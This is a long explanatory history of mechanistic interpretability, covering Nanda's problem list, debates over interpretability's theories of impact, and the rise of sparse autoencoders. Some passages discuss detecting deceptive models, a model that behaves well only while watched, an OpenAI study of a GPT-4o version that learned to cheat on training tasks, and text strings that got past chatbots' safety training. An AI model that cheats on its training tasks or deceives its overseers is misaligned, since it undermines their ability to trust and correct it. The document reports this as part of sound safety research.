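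The first problem on the list is harder, rated B to C, and involves reverse-engineering one MLP neuron in a one-layer language model as thoroughly as possible. One layer is the easiest case because no other component uses the neuron's output before it affects the prediction, so the weights show directly which next tokens it promotes. The researcher must also work backwards through the attention heads and token vectors to find what makes the neuron fire. Nanda was extremely excited about this kind of work and knew of no published example of a fully understood neuron in a transformer.

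### Which problems people took up

Volunteers recorded their progress in Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. By September 2025 it had links to work on about a dozen of the 33 algorithmic problems, six of the 38 on circuits in real language models, and none of the 23 on toy language models. These counts are rough, because people had to report their own results and some of the links lead to partial solutions or work that is only related. Even so, the algorithmic problems fairly clearly drew more work than the other two groups. Six of the seven for beginners had attracted a result or a volunteer, although Nanda was less excited about algorithmic tasks than about several other categories.

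It wasn't obvious when a neuron problem had been solved. One reader loaded a one-layer model, then wrote to Nanda about feeling lost, because the problem lacked the clear measure of success that the "Mary" task has. Nanda suggested browsing Neuroscope until the reader found a specific behaviour. That's sensible advice, but the beginner still has to choose a good question, which is difficult.

Nanda promoted the list widely and described one talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, as partly an ad for it. Newcomers had few other resources. When *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviewed the research, the field's most accessible introductions were still scattered across blog posts and lists, several of them by Nanda.

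Training programmes also pushed people towards interpretability. At ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability, according to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023). Interpretability hackathons run by the group Apart Research drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. An ARENA organiser objected in the comments that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that students chose interpretability because they had spent so much time around people doing it. Another commenter thought it was almost the only safety research in which a junior person could be productive. These factors explain why small-model circuits were popular, but they don't show that the field needed so many people working on them.

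In July 2024 Nanda noted on the list that it was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on. Its main omission was sparse autoencoders. The list had served as a guide to priorities for less than two years, though its exercises were presumably still just as useful for learning.

### Twenty reasons to look inside a model

Earlier in 2022, while still at Anthropic, Nanda had spent a few hours collecting arguments that interpretability would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* contains 20 of them, although its stated count is 19. Several propose that developers could check a finished model for bad goals, or just for deception, before releasing it. Others are scientific, such as finding out why a model misbehaves or predicting what larger models will do. Some are political, suggesting that regulators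 could require audits or that rival companies might trust each other more if they could examine each other's systems. Another proposal, called microscope AI, is to study a model's internals to find out what it has learned, without ever deploying it as an agent.

Nanda had a small discussion group rate the arguments out of ten. Speeding up other alignment research came first, detecting deception second and general auditing third, with cooperation between rivals last. The ratings were off the cuff, and Nanda asked readers not to take them seriously.

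The group's most useful disagreement was about when to use the tools. Nanda wanted to reserve them for auditing finished models, because training a model against a tool would probably break the tool. Hubinger's category "robust to training" describes this problem. A model that isn't trained this way gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside, so even a skilled deceiver might not know how to hide them. Nanda compared the model to a person whose mind is being read by sophisticated aliens. A commenter thought the comparison should be reversed, with five-year-olds reading an adult's mind.

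Rohin Shah of DeepMind preferred using interpretability tools during training to using them in audits. If an audit led developers to hold back a dangerous model, Shah expected another company to release something just as dangerous. If the audit found nothing wrong, the model would have been safe without it. But a tool used during training might stop deception from developing. A year later Shah added that this argument understated the value of audits, since companies that know a rival audits carefully may feel less pressure to race.

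*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) made a more focused case. It says that Anthropic's researchers were concentrating on superposition and that, once they had overcome it, they hoped to extend interpretability to large models, contribute to safety and reveal "beautiful structure" inside networks. Olah allowed that human effort might not be enough and that AI might have to do some of the interpreting. His case is easier to criticize than Nanda's longlist, where refuting one of the twenty loosely stated reasons leaves the others intact. If superposition can't be solved, or if a list of features turns out not to establish safety, most of Olah's plan is in doubt.

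### The engineers' objection

The first major objections came from researchers who wanted interpretability to be useful. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell surveyed more than 300 works and judged interpretability research largely unproductive. They wanted more work on diagnosing and debugging networks, on adversarial attacks and on benchmarks. A useful benchmark might involve planting a known flaw in a network and measuring whether people with a given tool can find it, which a convincing circuit diagram doesn't show.

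Stephen Casper developed the argument in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). As Charbel-Raphaël summarises it, nobody had publicly reported using an interpretability technique in a production system like ChatGPT. For example, the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion filtered its output by comparing each image's vector with those of a list of forbidden concepts. This method was crude, but interpretability research hadn't produced a better one. Casper also thought the field relied too heavily on human labour, seldom combined techniques and didn't scale, and that mechanistic work in particular depended on toy problems and cherry-picked examples.

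The cherry-picking objection applies to Nanda's list, in which he advised beginners to look for clean tasks with a clear answer. This is a good way to teach, but researchers who succeed on the cleanest circuits they can find learn little about their chances of understanding a circuit picked at random.

Casper also asked researchers to hold interpretability to the same standard as other research. In 2023 another group found strings of text that got past the safety training of several chatbots, without interpreting the models' internals. Charbel-Raphaël suspected that AI safety researchers would have been extremely excited about the same result if it had come from interpretability.

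Even the practical successes were limited. Casper's list of impressive papers includes a Redwood Research project to build a reliable detector of text describing injuries. One tool the researchers used highlighted the words that most influenced the detector, which helped people write examples that fooled it. Retraining cut the share of injuries it missed on ordinary test data from 2.5% to 0.003%. But someone using the tool still needed just 26 minutes to write a new example that fooled the detector, up from 13 before. Redwood had hoped to make this many times harder.

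### Objections to each route to safety

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël, who taught AI safety courses and had steered students towards interpretability, went through Nanda's longlist almost item by item. His recurring complaint was that for each goal, another method is more direct. For instance, he argued that anyone who wants companies to cooperate should work on governance.

The longlist's example of prediction is induction heads, which form suddenly and so might warn people that models can gain abilities abruptly. Charbel-Raphaël replied that researchers could already see the jump by testing whether the model copied random tokens. Interpretability explained the jump afterwards, as it did with grokking. Nanda's work on modular addition complicates this a little because it revealed a circuit growing while the test results were flat, but people had to notice grokking before anyone knew to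 look for the circuit. A commenter pointed out that nobody was claiming current tools could predict future systems. That is a fair defence of the long-term hope, but it doesn't provide an example of interpretability predicting a new ability.

Charbel-Raphaël used Hubinger's tree to assess whether interpretability could detect deception. Only the tree's top two levels offer tools against deceptive models, and Charbel-Raphaël estimated that the field had reached level two of eight. There might also be no deceptive plan to find, since a model could behave well because that is generally a good way to gain influence while being watched, without ever planning a particular betrayal. Charbel-Raphaël preferred to keep models reasoning in readable English and to monitor what they wrote.

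Hubinger answered in the comments that detecting deception without interpretability would be even harder, because a model needn't write its deception down legibly. In 2025 another commenter pointed to an OpenAI study of a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. The model showed no misalignment on the main behavioural test, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active than in the original model. The researchers had an easier job than an auditor with a single unfamiliar model, though, because they could compare the model with the original and knew how they had changed it.

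Charbel-Raphaël raised a different objection to the plan to list every feature, arguing that danger comes from how features combine, much as the properties of a molecule don't follow from a list of its atoms. If an auditor finds a feature for guns, the model may be dangerous or may just be good at recognising guns. The abilities people worry about, such as hacking, involve many harmless parts. This is a serious problem for Olah's route, because auditors would still have most of their work to do even with a complete list. Charbel-Raphaël also pointed out that "feature" lacks a definition. One reply was that biologists have learned a great deal using "gene" and "species", which are fuzzy too. That seems right for science but less reassuring for a safety guarantee.

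It was unclear what form the finished product of full reverse-engineering would take. Charbel-Raphaël thought a readable program equivalent to GPT-4 would be dangerous, since people could use it to build better models. A diagram might not explain much. For example, the "Mary" circuit shows why GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why those two names are the candidates in the first place. In a study of induction heads in a two-layer model, researchers refined their explanation four times to account for 86% of the loss.

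Ryan Greenblatt proposed a standard for success in the comments: researchers should be able to explain a randomly chosen part of a model well enough to preserve 90% of the benefit of training. This probably means recovering well over 99% of the loss, because early training brings large gains with little compute and later gains take far more. Even if human concepts made the explanation a thousand times shorter than the model, explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take about 200,000 pages. Greenblatt estimated that the well-known account of curve detectors recovered about half the loss, and well under 10% of the benefit of training. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed at something like this level to be useful, and saw an easier path for methods that start from a model's overall behaviour.

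### What the two sides conceded

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against judging basic research by its foreseeable uses. He said that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before people understood it, and that interpretability was the best available way to understand deep learning. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this defence would work for any research programme, and that somebody still has to compare them. Ngo conceded that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability, but complained that the post mostly asserted the value of its alternatives. Charbel-Raphaël admitted not having made the case for governance work.

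Shah defended DeepMind's interpretability research as a way to create abilities that other safety methods could use. In a debate between AI systems, for example, each might be able to challenge what the other was "thinking about" as well as what it said. Like Ngo, Shah doubted that anyone could plan backwards from such uses in detail. Shah had become less excited about working out circuits for algorithmic tasks by hand, since these projects kept applying the same techniques. Shah also favoured practical tasks, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them. In taking these positions, Shah accepted a good part of Casper's argument and weakened the case for the kind of project that Nanda's readers had taken up most.

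Shah also noted that many of the objections would apply to any attempt to build aligned AI. Charbel-Raphaël agreed, and said the real concern was that alignment received too much funding compared with governance. Abram Demski, who had read the post while considering a move into interpretability, accepted its criticism of listing features but wasn't put off, reasoning that if existing work was unimpressive, people could do better work.

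Around the end of 2024 Charbel-Raphaël reviewed the post and gave each claim a rough probability of having been right.

| Claim in 2023 | Probability of having been right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | over 90% |
| Reverse-engineering has no clear way forward | over 90% |
| Microscope AI isn't promising | 70–90% |
| Other methods usually do the job better | 30–70% |
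| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Listing all of a model's features isn't feasible | 30–70% |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | under 10% |

The lower confidence about listing features came mainly from sparse autoencoders, which worked better than Charbel-Raphaël had expected. The objection about what makes a feature dangerous remained. In the review, Charbel-Raphaël acknowledged one real success for microscope AI, in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. Charbel-Raphaël also regretted having dismissed the value of understanding models for its own sake.

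Looking back on the longlist, Nanda largely agreed with Ngo and Shah and preferred keeping many possible benefits in mind to planning backwards from one fragile account of how the research would help. By December 2025, however, Nanda's team at DeepMind was choosing its work by measured results on near-term tasks. Charbel-Raphaël still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy models. In 2025, researchers began to test that objection systematically by running interpretability tools and simple baselines on the same tasks.

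## 2023 to 2024: sparse autoencoders and shared tools take most of the effort

One of Casper's complaints in 2023 was that interpretability relied too heavily on human labour. In May of that year an OpenAI team tried giving the labour to a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, as follows:

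1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation, such as "fires on references to films".
2. GPT-4 sees only that explanation and predicts the neuron's activations on other passages.
3. The explanation's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations, with 1 as a perfect match.

OpenAI published the results for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

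GPT-4 may have been bad at explaining neurons, since people wrote better explanations than it did. But a polysemantic neuron may not have a short explanation. The scores couldn't distinguish between these two possibilities, though they were about what a believer in superposition would have expected. To find out, researchers had to apply the same labelling procedure to something other than neurons.

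The procedure can also give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. Leo Gao found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but not on most uses of "stop", yet the explanation "the word stop" scores well. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the score depends mostly on whether an explanation covers the cases where the neuron fires, and barely drops if the explanation also covers cases where it doesn't. This problem is worse for more specific units.

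### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic's team spent the year after "Toy Models of Superposition" trying all three approaches listed in that paper. It gave up on the first, training models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that forcing activations to be very sparse could remove superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic.

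They explained this using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, never two at once, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and guesses among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features.

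That left looking for features in a finished model, and the tool they settled on was the sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector of activations *x* and passes it through two layers. The first, the encoder, decides how active each dictionary entry is:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)

The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the entries' directions *dᵢ*, each weighted by its activation:

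*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this loss small:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, with strength λ, that pushes most of the activations to zero. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

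Suppose the model's activations have only two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both dimensions are polysemantic, since entry 3 uses each of them along with one other entry. On some token the activations are (1.2, 1.6). With λ = 0.4 and *b* = 0, the SAE could describe them in several ways:

| Description of (1.2, 1.6) | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
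|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 at 1.2 and entry 2 at 1.6 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Entry 3 at 2.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Entry 3 at 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Both descriptions are exact, but the one with a single nonzero entry has a lower penalty than the one with two. An encoder that produces the description with the lowest penalty could have *w₃* = (2.5, 2.5) and *b₃* = −5.2, which makes the third entry 3 + 4 − 5.2 = 1.8. With *w₁* = (1, −1), *w₂* = (−1.5, 1) and no constants, the other two entries are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero.

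The last row of the table also shows a defect called shrinkage. The SAE's loss is lowest when it outputs 1.8 for a true value of 2.0, because the lower output reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues later removed the penalty. Their version, TopK, keeps the *k* largest activations, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone, so training no longer pushes activations below their true values.

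Researchers have to work out what each dictionary entry means, because the training loss doesn't assign meanings. They collect text on which the entry fires, guess what the passages have in common, and then turn the entry up or down to see whether the model's output changes as their guess implies. A large dictionary has far too many entries to do this by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels, much as in Bills and colleagues' procedure.

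### Testing it on one layer

Bricken and colleagues chose what they called the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand", a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096 entries.

One entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which this entry fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When the researchers switched the entry off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team also trained a second model from a different random start and found a nearly identical entry (correlation 0.91). This is good evidence for one entry, but the team chose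 it, along with entries for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), because simple rules can identify those kinds of text.

To judge more typical entries, one of the team, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. For entries it was 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Anthropic's model Claude then did a version of the OpenAI test, and was significantly better at predicting the activations of entries than those of neurons. Claude also used its own explanations to pick out the tokens that each entry or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. So the choice of unit mattered, and GPT-4's limitations were probably not the only reason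 for the poor scores of GPT-2's neurons.

The SAE could have discovered patterns in English text rather than in the model, so the team shuffled the numbers in each of the model's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new SAE's entries fired on a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Training had evidently added something to the original model's activations beyond the patterns in the text.

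Larger dictionaries split entries into narrower ones. A dictionary with 512 entries had one entry for base64, while a dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third made no sense until somebody noticed that it fired on base64 that decodes into ordinary text. I doubt anyone would have thought to train a probe for that, and this kind of surprise remains the best argument for SAEs. But splitting also makes it hard to say how many features a model has. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is some ideal set of features which smaller dictionaries summarise. If that's wrong, a complete list of features, which was a goal of the 2022 agenda, may not exist.

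Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. This helped persuade people that the result wasn't peculiar to Anthropic's tiny model.

The passage that mattered most for later priorities was about cost. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Astral Codex Ten's explanation of the work for a general audience, quotes it at length. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as wide would need about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model itself. Anthropic's team was still optimistic, because much of the agenda would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and big AI companies are good at those.

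### Thirty-four million entries

Eight months later, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported results on Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was then selling to customers. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected abstract features there, and the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layer and sums the outputs of all earlier layers. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

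One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another entry responded to bugs in code, including division by zero and misspelt variable names, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Turning it up made the model invent an error message for correct code, while turning it down made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Other entries responded to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these, since a model can represent lying without being deceptive.

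The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. The team found a rough rule that a dictionary tends to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the text reaches about one divided by the number of working entries. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion working entries. In the 34-million-entry dictionary, 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they never fired in 10 million tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* the team guessed that it was orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding them in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Claude had.

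This result is rather awkward for a programme that needs the full list. The experiment shows that the method works on a commercial model, but also that the list can't be completed without algorithms that use much less compute.

The team compared SAEs with a simpler method for a few concepts. It took the handful of examples it had used to find each concept's entry and subtracted the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. The resulting directions were impossible to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model. But a handful of examples is very little data for building a probe, and the team said it remained to be seen whether SAEs had a compelling advantage in practice.

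### What "98% recovered" leaves out

In June 2024 OpenAI announced a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million entries, which Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the entries were dead, compared with up to 90% in some runs without their fixes. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so the compute required rises with each generation of models.

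By this time teams mostly judged SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity. A better SAE rebuilds the activations as accurately with fewer active entries, or more accurately with the same number. This is easy to measure and suits engineers, but an SAE can score well without explaining anything. With an unlimited dictionary, for example, it could give every activation vector its own entry and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active entry.

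A measure closer to the model's behaviour replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model carry on and checks how much worse its predictions become:

loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_model)

*L*_model is the model's ordinary loss, *L*_SAE is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and *L*_zero is the loss when the activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79%, and their largest recovered 94.5%.

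For GPT-4 the figure was 98.2%, but it was high partly because the GPT-4 team replaced the whole residual stream near the end of the network, where zeroing wrecks the model. For example, if the ordinary loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, a reconstruction that gives a loss of 2.18 scores 98.2%, however much the extra 0.18 matters. The team preferred to estimate the compute needed to train a model that performs only as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. By this measure, the dictionary lost the improvement that came from the other 90%. The 98.2% is also not comparable with Anthropic's 79%, which was for a single MLP layer.

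Neither number depends on whether people understand the entries. Gao and colleagues tried to account for this by replacing each entry's activations in GPT-2 Small with those predicted from its explanation. The model then did better than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, which is a weak baseline, although their automatic explanations could describe only simple patterns. They added that many features, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

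At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work, found nothing satisfactory, and trusted human judgement most. Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, called their loss a proxy for interpretability and didn't know how to tell whether they had balanced its two terms well. So in 2024 the field was putting much of its effort into improving a quantity that its own researchers didn't fully trust. That can be reasonable when there is nothing better to optimise, but it makes tests on practical tasks more urgent, and few existed yet.

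### What Sparsify put first

Published agendas soon reflected the new method. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research and one of the authors of the second SAE paper, saw "a relatively clear roadmap" to interpretability that would be useful for safety. Sharkey (2024), in *Sparsify*, set out five objectives in April, with rough dates by which a community of researchers might reach them:

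| Objective | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Better SAEs | now | 1 year |
| "Decompiled" networks that compute directly with features | 2 months | 1½ years |
| Circuits, and simpler accounts built on top of them | 3 months | 2 years |
| Fuller descriptions of what the features do | 6 months | open |
| Uses in safety | 6 months | open |

SAEs came first because the rest depended on them. Ordinary SAEs learn to copy a layer's activations, whether or not the network uses everything in them, and nobody had a satisfying way to apply them inside attention heads. Until researchers fixed these problems, they couldn't rebuild a whole network out of features. *Sparsify* also argued for starting with big datasets instead of chosen tasks. Researchers who start with a task, as in the "Mary" circuit project, assume that the network divides its work into the same tasks people do, and that attention heads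 are the right parts to study. Sharkey wanted to map the parts first and form hypotheses afterwards.

By the post's criterion, a good description balances accuracy against length, capturing most of what a network does with few parts. In the comments on *Sparsify*, a reader named Erik couldn't see how SAEs made anything shorter, since they add more features and lose some accuracy. Sharkey answered that the thing to describe is the network's behaviour on a whole dataset, which is much larger than the network, and that reusing the same features across many inputs compresses it. Erik still wanted definitions of "parts" and "compress", and Sharkey agreed that a formal version would help but didn't have one. I think Erik's objection was the stronger argument, because the agenda depended on a notion of length that nobody could yet calculate.

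Another commenter predicted that slightly improved SAEs would not give succinct explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. OpenAI's figure two months later was far lower, at 10%, even before anyone had explained the entries. The commenter still thought ambitious interpretability was a decent bet, with perhaps a 5% chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research, but worried that people believed the field was much further along than it was. Sharkey replied that the accuracy needed depends on the use. Auditing for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of a network, while building tools that stay reliable under training might require explaining nearly all of it. That answer is sensible, but an auditor would still have to know which 0.0001% to examine.

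### Apollo's list of projects

Three months after *Sparsify*, Apollo's interpretability team had finished several projects and was deciding what to do next. It published its options as *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas from Apollo Research* (2024), partly because Nanda's list of 200 problems was more than a year and a half old. The list names who proposed each idea. The team warned that not every member thought every idea was a high priority, so the order is only a loose ranking.

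Apollo Research put basic work on sparse dictionaries at the top of its list, beginning with transcoders. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, both using a few dictionary entries. Transcoders let researchers follow features through MLPs, which had blocked circuit analysis since 2021. The team wanted people to train good transcoders, write software for them and then use them to explain model behavior on randomly chosen inputs as well as familiar tasks.

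Attempts to understand one small network completely come further down the list. One proposal is to write Python code for every rule researchers can find in a tiny story-writing model, then compare how well the code and the model predict text. Another is to finish the work Olah and Cammarata began on image networks, using dictionaries in place of neurons. These projects test full reverse-engineering in ways that could visibly fail, so I would have ranked them higher.

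Access to models also limited who could test the ideas on Apollo's list. One idea was to check whether SAEs waste entries by learning pairs that point in opposite directions. A reply to the list immediately reported that only 286 of the 256,000 entries in a GPT-4 dictionary had a nearly opposite partner. A student couldn't have run this check, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4's activations.

### Tools for people outside the companies

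OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders browse their large dictionaries, and OpenAI also released its code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. But browsing only let outsiders look at examples from GPT-4 or Claude, not experiment on the models. Several groups worked to give outside researchers dictionaries they could experiment with.

SAELens, a software library begun by Joseph Bloom, lets people train SAEs on open models or load ones that others have trained. Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, gives each feature its own page, which shows the text that activates it and an automatic label, and lets users steer a model with it in the browser. People who can't program can use the site to check claims about features. In Apollo's list, one researcher asked for public benchmarks for SAEs and transcoders because it was very hard to tell whether a newly trained one was any good, and suggested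 Neuronpedia as the host.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two of its open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training them took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9B model, which is more than a university group could normally use. Students could then find circuits or steer the model without first training their own SAEs.

NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, both led from Northeastern University, let researchers experiment on the largest open models, which need more graphics processors than most universities have. A researcher uses NNsight to write a short program that reads or changes a model's activations, and the Fabric runs it on shared machines that already have the model loaded. The tools support experiments with SAEs, neurons or attention heads.

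Gemma Scope and SAELens made sparse autoencoder projects much easier to carry out than other kinds, and I suspect this did as much to concentrate effort on them as any argument about superposition. TransformerLens and its toy models had probably done the same for small circuits in 2022. A beginner with two months has good reason to choose a project whose most demanding step is already done, and a supervisor will find it easier to approve. But a method's popularity for these reasons isn't evidence that it is the best one available.

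Some of the people who had promoted SAEs soon began looking for alternatives. In August 2024 Sharkey posted work arguing that dictionary entries aren't basic units, since a second SAE can break them down further. By January 2025 Sharkey had turned to splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. DeepMind's team had cut back its SAE work but still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. By then Neuronpedia could display whole circuits traced with transcoders, as well as single features.

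Anthropic still used SAEs in 2026, though for a less ambitious purpose than listing every feature. In the June edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson described how researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look through the active features for clues, such as signs of distress or signs that the model recognises a test. This is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of them about grammar.

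Their fix was to average the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and train the SAE on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest entries concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new one's strongest entry concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new entries as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, at 74% against 95%, because averaging blurs the exact wording. This tradeoff may suit an auditor with a long transcript to read.

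## January to September 2025: twenty-nine authors list the open problems

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a roadmap with 29 authors, who came from 18 organisations and disagreed with one another. Nanda's list of 200 problems, *Sparsify* and Apollo's project ideas had each come from one person or one team. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, paid for the roadmap, and Apollo Research combined the contributions into one text. The authors posted a preprint on 27 January 2025, and Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) published a revised version in September.

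Lee Sharkey managed the project and merged the contributors' views where necessary. Bilal Chughtai, also at Apollo, did much of the framing and editing and drew the figures. The other authors helped write sections and commented on drafts, and Schmidt Sciences gave feedback. According to a disclaimer in the preprint, the text doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or employer. Stephen Casper, who had complained in 2023 about toy problems and cherry-picked examples, signed alongside people who had worked on them. The byline doesn't show what any author thinks of a given paragraph.

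Finding wording that 29 authors could agree on required breadth, as the definition of "understanding" shows. Sharkey and colleagues define it as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. People who want full reverse-engineering can accept the first part of this definition, while those who just want a better monitor can accept the second.

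### Decompose, describe, validate

The authors sort the open problems into three groups: methods, applications and what they call socio-technical problems, which concern policy and the field's habits. In the journal version, methods take up 18 pages, applications 8 and socio-technical problems 3.

They distinguish two kinds of method. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network split it into parts and ask what each part does. In the "concept-based" approach, researchers start with a human concept, such as honesty, and look for the part of the network that represents it, usually with a probe. The authors think reverse-engineering is necessary because networks often solve problems in ways people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, some image classifiers recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

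Reverse-engineering has three steps, and the authors find problems with each. Decomposition, the first, is where sparse autoencoders come in.

The second step is to describe what each part does, usually by looking for a common theme in the inputs that activate it most strongly. But people can find a plausible theme for a direction chosen at random, and the theme also depends on where the text comes from. In one study of the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings when they saw examples from different datasets.

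The third step is to validate the description. The authors admit that people in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list several tests. Researchers might use an explanation to predict a component's activity on new inputs, to predict an unusual failure, or to build a replacement part by hand, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors. The hardest test is to use the explanation for an engineering task and match or beat other methods, on tasks that weren't chosen to favor the explanation. Few interpretability researchers had tried this, and their results were inconsistent.

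### Eight complaints about sparse dictionaries

Sharkey and colleagues make eight criticisms of sparse autoencoders and their relatives, such as transcoders:

- **They lose too much.** Besides the heavy loss in GPT-4, the authors cite GPT-2 Small, where reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the SAE had trained on data for the task in question, and by 40% when it had trained on general text. Researchers can add an "error node" that carries whatever the SAE missed, but then one part of the explanation just means "everything else". Another group found that much of the error is predictable from the original activations, so the dictionaries are probably missing something systematic.
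- **They cost a lot.** The authors knew of no public attempt to cover every activation space in a model.
- **They assume that features are directions.** Probes and steering vectors work well enough to suggest that many concepts are. The stronger claim, that all of them are, is false for at least some models.
- **Sparse doesn't mean interpretable.** Training rewards a dictionary for using few entries, and this can make the entries worse.
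- **They ignore how features are arranged.** If a model places the days of the week around a circle, a dictionary with seven separate entries leaves out the fact that Monday is next to Tuesday, which the model may use to count days.
- **They don't suit every part of a network.** Nobody had a straightforward way to apply them to a representation spread over several attention heads or layers.
- **They describe activations and not mechanisms.** The weights do the computing. A dictionary lists what passes between the parts of the machine, and researchers need further work to find out what the parts do with it.
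- **They may lack the entry someone needs.** SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally had no good entry for refusing a harmful request, whereas SAEs trained on chat transcripts did. That is awkward for a method that people had hoped would find a network's basic units whatever text they trained it on.

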